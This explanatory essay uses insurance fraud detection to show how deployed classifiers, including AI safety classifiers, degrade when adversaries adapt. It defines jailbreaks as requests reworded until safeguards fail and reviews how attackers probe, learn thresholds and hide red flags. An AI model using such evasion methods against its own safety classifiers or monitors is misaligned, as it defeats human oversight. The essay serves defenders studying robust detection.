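# What the insurance fraud arms race shows about deployed classifiers under adaptive adversaries

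## How insurers screen claims and why a detector's performance can fall

Insurance fraud is deception meant to obtain an insurance payout, or insurance cover, on false terms. Insurers look for it using fixed rules, statistical models and human investigators. The models are classifiers that use what the insurer knows about a claim to label it suspicious or ordinary. Unlike a classifier that sorts photographs of plants, a fraud detector has opponents. Claimants supply much of its data, and some of them want it to make mistakes. They can also see which claims the insurer pays and which it refuses before they send the next one.

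AI companies face a similar problem. An AI safety classifier is a model that screens users' requests to an AI system or the system's answers, and blocks or reports dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some users reword a refused request until they find a jailbreak, an input that gets the system to give help its safeguards should refuse. In both insurance and AI, harmful cases are rare, human reviewers can check only a small fraction of all cases, and the people being screened learn from the outcome. The comparison is useful mainly because insurers have dealt with this problem for far longer, and their experience has produced court cases, natural experiments and audits to study.

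### One motor claim from report to payment

UK insurers detected at least 98,400 frauds in 2024, including 51,700 motor insurance cases, according to trade association figures in Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025).

Insurance fraud takes several forms. In a staged accident, people arrange, provoke or invent a collision to claim for it. In an exaggerated claim, the event is real but the claimant inflates the repair bill, the injury or the cost of a hire car. Fraudsters use forged documents, such as altered receipts or medical notes, to support claims for losses that were smaller than stated or never happened. They use synthetic media (images, documents, audio or video made or altered with generative AI) for the same purpose, and Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, reports that this is increasing. Ghost brokers sell invalid policies, typically to young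 drivers through social media. Insurance Times' *We work tirelessly to root out fraud* describes how the buyers end up uninsured without knowing it.

In a hypothetical claim, a driver reports a low-speed collision 19 days after taking out her policy and submits a repair estimate 50% above the insurer's average. Neither fact proves fraud, but both are red flags, observable features that are more common in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. *Section 2698.30* of the California Code of Regulations defines a red flag more loosely, as any fact or event that, alone or with others, supports an inference of possible fraud.

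The insurer's software turns red flags into a fraud score, a number that ranks how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. The arithmetic can be very simple. *Dialogue to Detection* (2026), a design for a screening system, has four checks on the customer's record:

- whether the claim came within 30 days of the start of the policy
- whether it costs more than 1.2 times the average for the product
- whether the customer has more than five missed or rejected payments
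- whether more than four customer profiles share a postcode

Each check gives a value between 0 and 1, and the score is their average. The invented claim fails the first two checks and passes the others, so it scores 0.5.

Working systems use more information. Italy's insurance regulator, IVASS, runs a shared archive that computes 22 indicators for every motor claim from data on the people and vehicles involved. Each indicator has its own threshold, and according to IVASS's *Relazione antifrode 2023* (2025), insurers use the combined score to plan their investigations. Some models also use connections between claims. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that links each claim to its policyholder, broker, garage and loss expert, and gives higher scores to claims close to known frauds in that network.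 If the driver's garage had also repaired cars in three proven frauds, her score would rise whatever she wrote on the form.

The insurer then sends claims above a threshold to a person for review and pays the rest directly. Staffing largely determines the threshold. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, studied data from Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, which regards manual review of the top 2% to 6% of ranked claims as realistic. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without a formal investigation.

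If the driver's claim crosses the threshold, it goes to the special investigation unit, the insurer's team that examines suspicious claims in depth. Section 2698.36 of the California Code of Regulations requires the unit to investigate every credible referral, including those a computer generates, unless a preliminary look makes it reasonably clear that the red flags have an innocent cause. The investigators analyse the file, interview witnesses, search industry databases, preserve the evidence and write up their findings.

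At Fremtind the inquiry can end in three ways. Investigators may dismiss the suspicion, and the insurer then treats the claim as legitimate. They may remain suspicious but lack the evidence for a police report, or they may have enough to file one. Their work also feeds back into the screening, through what Campo and Antonio (2023), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, call the fraud detection cycle. Insurers write rules from past investigations, use them to flag new claims, and change them based on the results of investigating those claims.

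Some referrals begin with something an employee notices rather than with a score. In one Fremtind case, staff were pricing parts for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000 when they noticed that the interior did not match the registered chassis number. The car's electronics turned out to carry the identity of a vehicle stolen abroad.

In Italy, policyholders and other drivers reported 2,490,815 motor claims in 2023. Insurers classed 652,187 of these (26%) as exposed to fraud risk, examined 293,450 (12%) in depth, and closed 37,326 (1.5%) without payment because of anti-fraud work. Only 3,088 led to a criminal complaint.

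### Error rates when fraud is rare

Three rates describe how well such a system works. The detection rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags. The hit rate is the share of investigated claims that turn out to be fraudulent.

When fraud is rare, a detector's hit rate (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) can be far below its detection rate (the share of fraudulent claims it flags), though people often confuse the two. For example, if 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a good detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 16 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones. If investigators pursue all 65, their hit rate is about 25%, and about three in four of the people they question have done nothing wrong.

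In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, and investigators examine every flag, then

hit rate = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the honest claims dominate the bottom of that fraction. The Norwegian data show how severe this can get. Goldar and colleagues' best model, which looked for claims that Fremtind had refused and reported as suspected money laundering, placed almost two-thirds of them in the top few per cent of its ranking. Its average precision, roughly the hit rate averaged over the possible thresholds, was 2.3%. The dataset held just 148 such claims and vastly more legitimate ones. (Some of the other claims near the top were ordinary frauds, so the figure overstates the wasted effort.)

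The hit rate also depends on how many claims the insurer investigates. At the insurer that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues studied, investigators looked at under 1% of claims each year and labelled fewer than half of those as fraud. The Italian insurers examined 12% of claims and closed 13% of those without payment. Nobody can rank the detectors from these figures, since a team that examines only its most suspicious files will nearly always have a higher hit rate than one that examines many more. An insurer's hit rate can also change over time for this reason. In the province of Gorizia, the share of claims that insurers examined rose by 5.8 percentage points in 2023, and the share of examined claims that they closed without payment fell by 7.4 points, to 6.8%. Wider investigation alone could cause such a fall.

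The hit rate is the only one of the three rates that an insurer can calculate from its own files. The detection rate requires a count of the frauds that nobody noticed. Campo and Antonio built their simulator partly for this reason. It gives each artificial claim both a true label and the label that an investigation would have produced, while real insurers have only the second.

### Four explanations for a fall in the figures

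Suppose the hit rate in the invented example drops from 25% to 14% while the threshold stays the same. A manager could not conclude from the drop alone that fraudsters have learned to beat the detector, because any of four changes could cause it. One is adversarial drift, a change people make to the data in response to the detector, in order to avoid detection. Another is natural drift, a change in the data unrelated to avoiding detection. A third is displacement, in which fraud moves to another scheme, place or insurer after one route closes. Finally, the insurer may have changed how it labels or counts fraud.

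| What changed | Frauds present | Frauds confirmed | Claims flagged | Hit rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 20 | 16 | 65 | 25% | 80% |
| Fraudsters learn to avoid the red flags (adversarial drift) | 20 | 8 | 57 | 14% | 40% |
| More honest claims show red flags (natural drift) | 20 | 16 | 114 | 14% | 80% |
| Half the fraudsters go to another insurer (displacement) | 10 | 8 | 57 | 14% | 80% |
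| The insurer demands stronger proof before recording fraud (labelling) | 20 | 9 | 65 | 14% | 80% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. The rows for adversarial drift and displacement look the same in the insurer's files, with 57 flags and 8 confirmed frauds, but the detector has lost half its power under adversarial drift and none under displacement. A full check of the unflagged claims would find 12 frauds under adversarial drift and 2 under displacement. A random audit, which fully checks randomly chosen claims, estimates that difference at lower cost.

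*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010), an overview of how classifiers handle changing data, distinguishes changes in the share of cases in each class from changes in what the cases within a class look like. This distinction helps separate the causes in the table. Displacement changes how common fraud is, adversarial drift changes what frauds look like, and natural drift changes what honest claims look like. A labelling change alters only what the insurer records.

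Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift by three features: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it works to that classifier's disadvantage. Their attacker begins with probes, which are test cases submitted only to find out what gets through. In insurance, a small claim could serve as a probe. Evidence of adversarial drift would therefore be a change in fraudulent claims that corresponds to what the detector flags. If an insurer starts to flag claims made in the first 30 days of a policy, and proven frauds then cluster in the fifth and sixth weeks while the timing of honest claims stays the same, avoidance is the likely cause. The case is stronger still if insurers without the rule see no such cluster.

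In **natural drift**, honest claims often change too, and the change appears whether or not an insurer uses the detector. In Italy, for example, IVASS tracks the share of motor claims that involve a driver with an expired or invalid licence. During the pandemic, emergency rules extended the validity of licences until June 2022, which distorted the statistic for those years although no one was trying to manipulate it. Timing is another, weaker clue to whether a change is natural drift. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel site Booking.com observe that fraudsters tend to change their methods gradually, whereas changes to a company's own platform tend to shift the data all at once. They also note that the data can change because an earlier filter improves and catches the easy cases first. If an insurer blocks more ghost-broker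 policies at the application stage, for instance, its claims model will receive fewer frauds, and those will be harder to detect. This counts as natural drift because no fraudster has reacted to the claims model.

Under **displacement**, the old fraud should become rarer and something similar should appear elsewhere soon afterwards. One insurer's records can rarely show both changes, so the test needs pooled data from several insurers, regions or types of policy. Without evidence of the rise elsewhere, the fall could equally be due to deterrence, meaning that people don't attempt fraud because they expect to be caught. According to Aviva's account of 2025, reported by Insurance Times, fraudsters are moving away from staged collisions and towards exaggerated claims for repairs, hire cars and injuries. This may be displacement, but Aviva does not show that the same people switched or that better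 detection of staged collisions drove them to it. Higher repair costs would also make exaggeration more tempting, even without better detection. Displacement is also hard to distinguish from adversarial drift when the new scheme targets the same insurer.

**Labelling and counting.** A sudden shift in the figures on the date of a rule change is the obvious sign that a fall comes from labelling or counting. The best check is to label a fixed set of old files under both the old and new rules. If the fall disappears, it was an artefact. IVASS (2024) wrote to Italian motor insurers after several years of checks had shown that each company used its own criteria for counting claims closed through anti-fraud work. The letter set common criteria, which require documented checks beyond the ordinary handling of a claim. They include cases in which the claimant withdrew after such checks, so even the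 corrected count is not a count of proven fraud. In 2026 the regulator proposed a new reporting form with additional data (IVASS, 2026), which may create another break in the series. Goldar and colleagues note that staff at Fremtind used the internal code for suspicious but unproven cases more often as the years went by. The record £233 million of suspect claims that Aviva uncovered in 2025 is its first total to include the Direct Line brands.

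### Why labels arrive late and old methods return

All of these tests depend on knowing which claims were fraudulent, which takes time to establish. Investigators have to interview people and gather documents, and a criminal case takes far longer. Of the complaints that Italian insurers filed over claims in 2017, 57% had reached a conclusion by the time of IVASS's report on 2023, compared with 9% of those filed in 2023. A conclusion does not always establish whether a claim was fraudulent. The 16,492 complaints from 2017 to 2023 had so far led to 1,291 convictions, and the authorities had shelved 3,640. Most claims never get a label because nobody investigates them, and a model trained only on investigated claims reflects investigators' habits in choosing cases (selection bias).

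Delays in confirming fraud can make a detector's performance appear to fall when it hasn't. An analyst who compares this autumn's claims with last autumn's will find fewer confirmed frauds this year because investigators have had less time to confirm them. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing both groups at the same age, for instance by counting only the frauds that investigators confirmed within six months of the claim. Delay also gives successful fraudsters more time before insurers can respond. Tax and colleagues explain that until the labels come in, an analyst can notice drift only if the incoming cases look different as a whole. Fraudulent claims that closely resemble ordinary ones may not produce a noticeable difference.

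The same team reports that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to check whether the system still catches them. A retry takes little effort and may succeed, because companies retrain models on recent data, in which an abandoned scheme hardly appears, and retire rules that no longer catch anyone. A rule may catch no one because fraudsters know about it, in which case retiring it lets the old scheme work again. Insurers therefore have reason to keep old frauds in their test data long after a scheme seems dead, and to be cautious about retiring rules that have stopped catching anyone. It is much less clear how often fraudsters retry old methods. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was limited insight into how fraudsters respond and adapt, and their experience comes from online commerce, where a failed attempt is quicker and cheaper to repeat than a car crash.

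## What theory predicts when claimants respond to the detector

Little data exists on how fraudsters adapt, so much of the thinking about it relies on models. Economists have asked how many claims an insurer should investigate when the chance of getting caught affects how many people cheat. Computer scientists have asked how to train a classifier when people can change the data it receives about them. Some of these models reach an equilibrium where the detector still works, though less well than before, and others never settle. The outcome depends mostly on how easily fraudsters can change the features the detector uses and on what they know about it.

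### Which claims to investigate

Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, built a model that stays close to how insurers work. In it, a policyholder who has had no accident decides whether to invent one. She gains the value of the claim if the insurer pays, but if investigators catch her, she gets nothing and may owe a fine. Cheating also has a moral cost for her, which varies from person to person and which the insurer can't observe. She cheats if the expected gain outweighs that cost. For any given probability of detection, then, only people whose moral cost is below a critical value cheat. A higher probability of detection lowers that value, so fewer people cheat, and at some point even people with no scruples stop.

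The insurer sees only the red flags. With 13 yes-or-no flags, a claim can show any of 8,192 combinations. For each combination the insurer compares how often it occurs among fraudulent claims with how often it occurs among honest ones. This is the likelihood ratio. A combination that appears in 3% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones has a ratio of 3. Ranking claims by this ratio is the same as ranking them by their probability of fraud, because Bayes' rule gives

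odds of fraud, given the flags = likelihood ratio × odds of fraud among all claims.

Dionne and colleagues proved that the cheapest policy is to set a cut-off on this ranking, have the special investigation unit audit every claim above it, and pay every claim below it. With a lower cut-off, the insurer spends more on investigating honest people and loses less to undetected fraud. If audits had no effect on how many people cheat, the insurer could simply audit each claim whose probability of fraud exceeds *c*/*t*, where *c* is the cost of the audit and *t* is the value of the claim.

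The cut-off can differ between groups of customers. In the model, the insurer should audit more claims from groups that cheat more often, or whose cheating falls more when detection improves.

### The model applied to a European car insurer

Dionne and colleagues studied theft and collision claims from a large European insurer. They compared 673 files that the insurer's investigators had classed as established or suspected fraud with files judged honest, most of which came from a random sample of about 1,000 claims that had aroused no suspicion. Using a regression, they identified 13 useful red flags, such as falsified documents, changes to the original claim, and harassment of staff to get a quick settlement.

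They put fraud at 8% of claims, the average claim at €1,284 and the cost of an audit at €280. An audit therefore breaks even when the probability of fraud is 280/1,284, or about 22%. The best cut-off sends 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones to the investigators. That comes to 9.2% of all claims, of which 57.8% are fraudulent.

The insurer received about 500,000 claims over the period, so fraud would have cost it €51 million if it had audited nothing. Under the model's policy, it would spend about €13 million on audits and refuse about €34 million in fraudulent claims, a net saving of €21 million. Fraud and audits together would cost €61.60 per policyholder if the insurer audited every claim, compared with €22.60 if it audited none and €13.21 with the best cut-off.

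This calculation leaves out deterrence by assuming that the same number of people cheat however many claims the insurer audits. Dionne and colleagues simplified it this way because the size of the deterrence effect depends on how moral costs vary among policyholders, which nobody can observe. They note that the saving would be larger with deterrence.

Other assumptions make the saving look too large. The model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but real investigations, such as those at Fremtind, don't always do so. If the European insurer's investigators could prove only half of the frauds they examined, the same audits would save about €4 million instead of €21 million. The €21 million is also a saving relative to no auditing. This insurer already had an investigation unit, so the figure isn't the gain over what it was doing before.

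### Audits that lose money but deter fraud

Among the combinations of flags that the calibrated policy audits, the least suspicious has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which implies a 22% probability of fraud. An audit breaks even at that probability, as expected when the calculation leaves out deterrence. If audits also discourage cheating, the best cut-off can be lower, and the insurer should then audit some claims on which it expects to lose money.

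Suppose the same insurer considers auditing another 1,000 claims, 15% of which are fraudulent. The audits would cost €280,000 and save about €193,000 in refused claims, for a direct loss of about €87,000. But they would also raise the probability of detection by about 0.4 percentage points for everyone thinking of cheating. Each deterred fraud saves the insurer €611 on average, because the insurer would have had a 33% chance of paying out €1,284 and a 67% chance of paying €280 for an audit. The extra audits are therefore worth making if they deter at least 143 of the year's 40,000 frauds, or 0.36%. Some of the few measurements of deterrence come from natural experiments in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

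The insurer also has to commit to these audits in advance, because deterrence only works on people who haven't yet decided whether to cheat. Once a claim arrives, the decision has been made, and the insurer can save money by skipping any audit that it expects to cost more than it recovers. If policyholders know that it will do so, the deterrence disappears. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, found that the equilibrium of an insurance market depends on whether insurers can make this commitment credible.

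Suppose an insurer cannot commit to an audit policy and faces a group of claims that all look alike to it. If fewer than 22% of them were fraudulent, the insurer would audit none, and more people would cheat. If more than 22% were fraudulent, it would audit them all, and cheating would stop being worthwhile. As long as enough people are willing to cheat, the only equilibrium is a fraud rate of 22%, with the insurer auditing just often enough to keep it there. An insurer that can commit in advance can hold fraud below that level. A published audit policy or a fixed investigation budget might provide that commitment, and so might a reputation, provided customers can observe how often the insurer investigates.

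For the same reason, Dionne and colleagues argue that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A manager judged on recovered money minus costs would drop the audits that save money only by deterring fraud, because the unit gets no credit for claims that nobody files.

Bonuses for investigators can cause a similar problem. In the calibration, drivers without damage cover had a fraud rate of about 10%, and the best policy gave a hit rate of 70% on their claims. For customers with neither of the model's two personal risk markers, the fraud rate was about 6% and the hit rate was 62%. If investigators received the same bonus for every fraud they caught, they would concentrate on drivers without damage cover and neglect everyone else. Dionne and colleagues propose paying more per catch where catches are rarer, so that the expected bonus is the same for each audit.

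### Fixed rules and random audits

Dionne and colleagues recount that earlier audit theory favoured random audits. If an insurer audited every claim and audits always revealed the truth, nobody would cheat. The insurer could then audit slightly fewer claims, chosen at random, and still deter everyone at a lower cost. In practice, insurers mostly use fixed rules to choose which claims to audit.

The two are consistent in the model because the claimant can't control which flags her claim will show. The insurer follows a fixed rule, but a person inventing an accident doesn't know whether her documents will be delayed or an expert will raise an alert. To her, the audit is a lottery with a 67% chance of losing, even though the insurer doesn't select claims at random.

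This works only as long as claimants can't predict or control the flags. In *Insurance Claims Fraud*, Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner consider an insurer that audits only claims above a threshold. They point out that this becomes very ineffective once policyholders, or a third party such as a garage, learn something about the threshold. A garage that knows it is €2,000 can write estimates for €1,950. Random selection has no threshold to discover, so it becomes more valuable as claimants learn the fixed rules. Picard's survey of the field, *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025), allows for both fixed and random verification, and for basing either on fraud signals. In practice, an insurer could routinely audit high-scoring claims and a small random sample of the others.

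Müller and colleagues also show that an insurer trying to minimise its costs shouldn't always try to eliminate fraud. Their model concerns exaggerated losses rather than invented accidents. With an audit cost of 10% of the average loss and claims inflated by 20%, auditing is worth its cost only if more than about 8% of claimants inflate their claims. (Their model has no red flags to target the audits, so every audit falls on an average claim.)

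### When fraudsters can hide a red flag

Suppose 8% of claims are fraudulent, and a red flag appears in 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. Of 10,000 claims, 800 are fraudulent and 9,200 are honest, so the flag appears on 240 fraudulent claims and 460 honest ones. About 34% of the 700 flagged claims are therefore fraudulent. At the European insurer's costs, auditing all 700 produces a net gain of about €112,000.

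Now suppose half the fraudsters learn to hide the flag. It still appears on 460 honest claims but on only 120 fraudulent ones, so the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent falls to 120/580, or 21%. This is just under the 22% break-even point, so the audits now lose about €8,000. The insurer still investigates just as many honest customers as before.

Dionne and colleagues give a general condition for a flag to remain informative. If fraudulent claims would naturally show it with probability *α*F and honest claims show it with probability *α*N, and a share *s* of fraudsters can switch it off, the flag still indicates fraud as long as

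(1 − *s*) *α*F > *α*N.

In the example the left side is 15% and the right side is 5%, so the flag easily meets the condition, even though auditing on it alone no longer pays. The flag would keep some information until 83% of fraudsters could hide it, but it stops justifying an audit by itself once about 47% can. Between those two points the insurer should keep the flag in the score, because it can combine with other flags to push a claim over the cut-off. Deterrence might also justify auditing on the flag alone.

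When fraudsters can hide some flags, the best policy in the model is still a cut-off, but the insurer detects a smaller share of fraud at each false-positive rate. The model therefore predicts a stable equilibrium with a less accurate detector. This result depends partly on the assumptions that the insurer already knows how many fraudsters can hide each flag and that nobody learns anything new. Dionne and colleagues left for future work the case where fraudsters gradually learn to conceal evidence and insurers change their red flags in response.

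In that case, the insurer could repeatedly drop and restore the flag. Suppose the insurer drops the flag because audits based on it lose money. If hiding the flag takes any effort, fraudsters will stop hiding it, and 34% of the claims that show it will again be fraudulent. The insurer then has a reason to restore it.

### Adversarial classification

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) found a cycle of this type in a simulation of email spam. They treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change spam messages but not legitimate ones. The classifier uses a standard method called naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the total score of its words is too high.

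The adversary looks for the changes that bring a message's total below the limit with the least effort, and makes them if the message is worth that effort. The classifier can respond by working out, for each message that looks innocent, which spam messages the adversary would have disguised in exactly this way, and adding their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. This works because the adversary makes only the changes that take the least effort, which limits the number of originals a disguised message could have come from.

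Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the simulated adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to account for the adversary missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the adversary had to replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one designed for the adversary missed 164.

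The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but the classifier had a large advantage. Each side knew all of the other's costs and payoffs, and the adversary assumed that the filter was unaware of it. Dalvi and colleagues say that neither side is likely to have such complete knowledge in practice, though each may be able to make a rough guess.

They then let both sides keep responding to each other in the version of the game where the adversary adds words. The two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer would add words typical of honest mail, and the retrained filter would learn to associate those words with spam. The spammer would then stop using them, the next filter would stop associating them with spam, and the spammer would go back to them. The same mechanism could explain Tax and colleagues' report from Booking.com that fraudsters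 sometimes retry old methods. The filter's performance did not collapse, though, and in every round the filter designed to anticipate the adversary did much better than one that wasn't.

### Strategic classification

The spammer in that game is purely hostile. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a broader situation in which anyone, honest or not, may change their data to get a better decision. One player, Jury, first publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and changes his features if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making the changes. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features.

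Their opening example is a school that finds pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school starts to admit pupils on this basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, so the number of books predicts success only as long as the school doesn't use it for admissions.

For many cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found a simple and nearly optimal response. Jury should rank people by how hard their features are to acquire, and raise the threshold by the most effort a Contestant will make to pass. Suppose an insurer wants to pay claims that have at least five supporting documents, and knows that claimants will produce up to two more to get paid. It should ask for seven. Claimants who started with five or six will find the extra documents, and those who started with four or fewer will give up.

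The solution has two drawbacks. Honest claimants with five documents now have to find two more. The insurer also loses the information in any feature that claimants can freely change, however well it predicted fraud in the old data. This is another reason to expect a detector that is stable but less accurate and relies on fewer features than the original.

The method requires that the cost of reaching a given set of features not depend on where the person started. Hardt and colleagues proved that without this condition, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. Jury also has to know the costs. To test how much errors in the costs matter, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and gave their method costs that differed from the simulated spammers' true ones. It still did better than a standard classifier when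 the spammers made even small changes. But the simulated spammers always chose the best available response, so the test doesn't show how real ones would behave.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes earlier research as showing that classifier design alone fundamentally cannot escape gaming. The paper models a series of classifiers with rising difficulty and rewards, in which people can genuinely improve as well as fake their features. Genuine improvement has limited use in insurance, because a person who never had an accident can't make the claim honest.

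### Performative prediction

Insurers usually retrain their models on recent claims rather than calculate the best response to a strategic opponent. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. Fraud detection is one of their examples, because the detector in use influences what the next frauds look like.

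Let *θ* stand for the model's settings, such as the weight it gives each red flag, and D(*θ*) for the claims that arrive when the insurer uses that model. Retraining means choosing the model that would have made the smallest errors on the claims that arrived under the previous one. A model is stable if retraining on the claims that arrive under it gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

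*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the claims shift when the model changes by one unit, and *γ* measures how sharply the model's errors grow as its settings move away from the best fit. *β* limits how much the slope of the error curve can change when the settings or the data change a little. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is 0.5, a distance of 16 shrinks to at most 8, then 4, then 2. Retraining may never converge if the ratio is 1 or more, if *γ* is zero, or if no finite *β* exists. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also states that convergence is not guaranteed when any of the assumptions fails.

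Roughly, then, a small change to the detector must cause only a small change in the frauds. This is plausible if fraudsters differ enough that each tightening of a rule affects only a few of them, and much less plausible if they all switch at once. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest counterexample, the outcome jumps from one value to the other as soon as the model crosses a halfway point. The insurance equivalent would be an insurer that can watch only one of two garages. Fraud moves to the other garage, the insurer retrains its model and sends the investigators there, and the fraud moves back. In the original example, the best choice is the halfway point, but retraining never finds it because it always jumps from one extreme to the other.

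Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with credit data on 18,357 people, in which loan applicants could manipulate three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but the model swung back and forth without settling when they responded strongly. An analyst can make convergence more likely by penalising large weights, which raises *γ*, but the resulting model fits the data less closely.

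A stable model may also be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it must be close to the best possible model if the data responds only weakly to the detector, but this guarantee doesn't hold when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining reliably converges to the worst model available when *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*. An insurer whose model had stopped changing from year to year might conclude that it had won, when retraining had only settled on a poor model.

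Two of the theory's assumptions fit insurance badly. The first is that the same model always produces the same data, which implies that fraudsters have no memory. An insurer that brought back its 2020 model would face fraudsters who had learned a good deal since then. The second is that each round of retraining uses correct labels for the new claims, but insurers lack labels for most of them.

### A stable equilibrium or an endless chase

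The models predict a stable but less accurate detector when fraudsters respond gradually, the useful features are hard to fake, and the insurer plans for the response. They predict a continuing cycle of evasion and retraining when disguises are easy to adopt and drop and the insurer trains only on the latest data. Both outcomes could occur within one insurer's system. A rule about the first 30 days of a policy should lose most of its value once people know about it, because fraudsters can easily wait longer before claiming. Avoiding every garage, broker and expert with links to past fraud is much harder, so the network features that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues studied should remain useful for longer.

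When insurers and claimants keep adapting to each other, retraining the detector more often doesn't always help the insurer. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, modelled populations of lenders and borrowers who adapt over time with only partial knowledge of each other. Lenders choose how strict to be, and unqualified borrowers choose between improving their finances and faking them. In the basic version, lenders tended to become strict, so good borrowers had to make extra effort. Better detection of faking reduced that effort. But when lenders retrained faster, the population could end up in a state where most unqualified borrowers faked their data. When strict lenders told rejected applicants how to improve, the model produced cycles in which lenders relaxed, faking increased, lenders became strict again, and borrowers went back to improving.

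The learning method also matters. *Halving* is a textbook algorithm that follows the majority vote of all the rules still under consideration and discards those that turn out to be wrong. On ordinary data it makes few mistakes, provided one of the rules is correct. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that it can be wrong in every round against people who adapt to the current rule. The same paper gives a different algorithm, designed for opponents who respond, that limits the number of mistakes even in the worst case. The limit rises with the number of disguises available to each person.

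### How much fraudsters would have to know

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from what they assume about fraudsters' knowledge.

| Model | What the fraudster knows | Closest match in insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Dionne and colleagues, basic version | The probability of being caught | A well-informed policyholder |
| Müller and colleagues | The probability of an audit, but not the criteria | A well-informed policyholder |
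| Hardt and colleagues | The classifier and the cost of every change | A garage or lawyer who handles many claims |
| Dalvi and colleagues | The classifier, and both sides' costs and payoffs | A corrupt employee with access to the model |

Few ordinary policyholders know even the probability of being caught. Dionne and colleagues therefore tried a version of the model where people start with a guess and revise it after hearing what happened to other fraudulent claims. Their main conclusions still hold, because more audits lead people to expect more audits. But people's beliefs can be far from the truth. If investigators audit 67% of fraudulent claims, someone who hears about two fraudulent claims has an 11% chance of hearing that neither was audited. The model also assumes that people hear about a fair sample of claims. If successful cheats talk more than those who got caught, people will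 underestimate the risk, and the insurer will get less deterrence for its money.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek argue that it is unrealistic to assume attackers know the classifier perfectly. They asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about it to build an attack, and found efficient methods against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The four-check score in *Dialogue to Detection* is a linear classifier. Hardt and colleagues likewise warn that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions.

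Learning what a detector flags is much harder for a claimant than for a spammer. A spammer can send thousands of test messages for almost nothing. A claimant needs a policy and a plausible loss for every test, waits weeks for an answer, and risks prosecution. The answer is also hard to interpret, since an insurer may pay a suspicious claim because its investigators are busy, or refuse an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to fraud. A single policyholder can therefore learn very little. A garage, a lawyer or an organised ring can compare the outcomes of many claims, so models that assume a well-informed opponent apply mainly to them. An insurer probably faces both groups, and its detector may keep working against ordinary policyholders for years while the professionals learn to avoid it.

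## Laboratory tests of fraud models against simulated fraudsters

Theory leaves open how much a well-informed fraudster could gain. Researchers have tried to measure this by training a fraud model, having a program search for frauds that the model fails to flag, and counting the successes. Most of this work concerns bank and card payments, and only a little uses insurance claims.

### Machine-generated insurance claims

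In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) used a public dataset of 1,000 records with 38 features each and kept 200 records for testing. Despite the title, the records look like motor claims, since the most influential features include incident severity, vehicle claim size and the policyholder's hobbies. Pang and Li trained five models and attacked two of them, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees).

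The simulated fraudster was a program that learned to generate whole records. It had no access to the training data or the models' inner workings, but it could use a model's classifications of its records to adjust them. Pang and Li describe no limit on which features it could set or how often it could try. They report that 99% of its attacks succeeded, and that accuracy fell from 75% to 1% for the LSTM and from 81% to 1% for XGBoost.

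An insurer can conclude much less from these numbers than it might seem. A model that missed every fraud would still be right about most honest claims, so the 1% accuracy can hardly have been measured on the same mix of claims as the original 75%. It is also unclear in what sense the generated records are fraudulent. The abstract mentions subtle changes to real claims, but the generator starts from random numbers, so its records don't correspond to any actual accident or policyholder. A perfect copy of an honest claim would count as a successful attack, even though the model would be right to classify it as honest.

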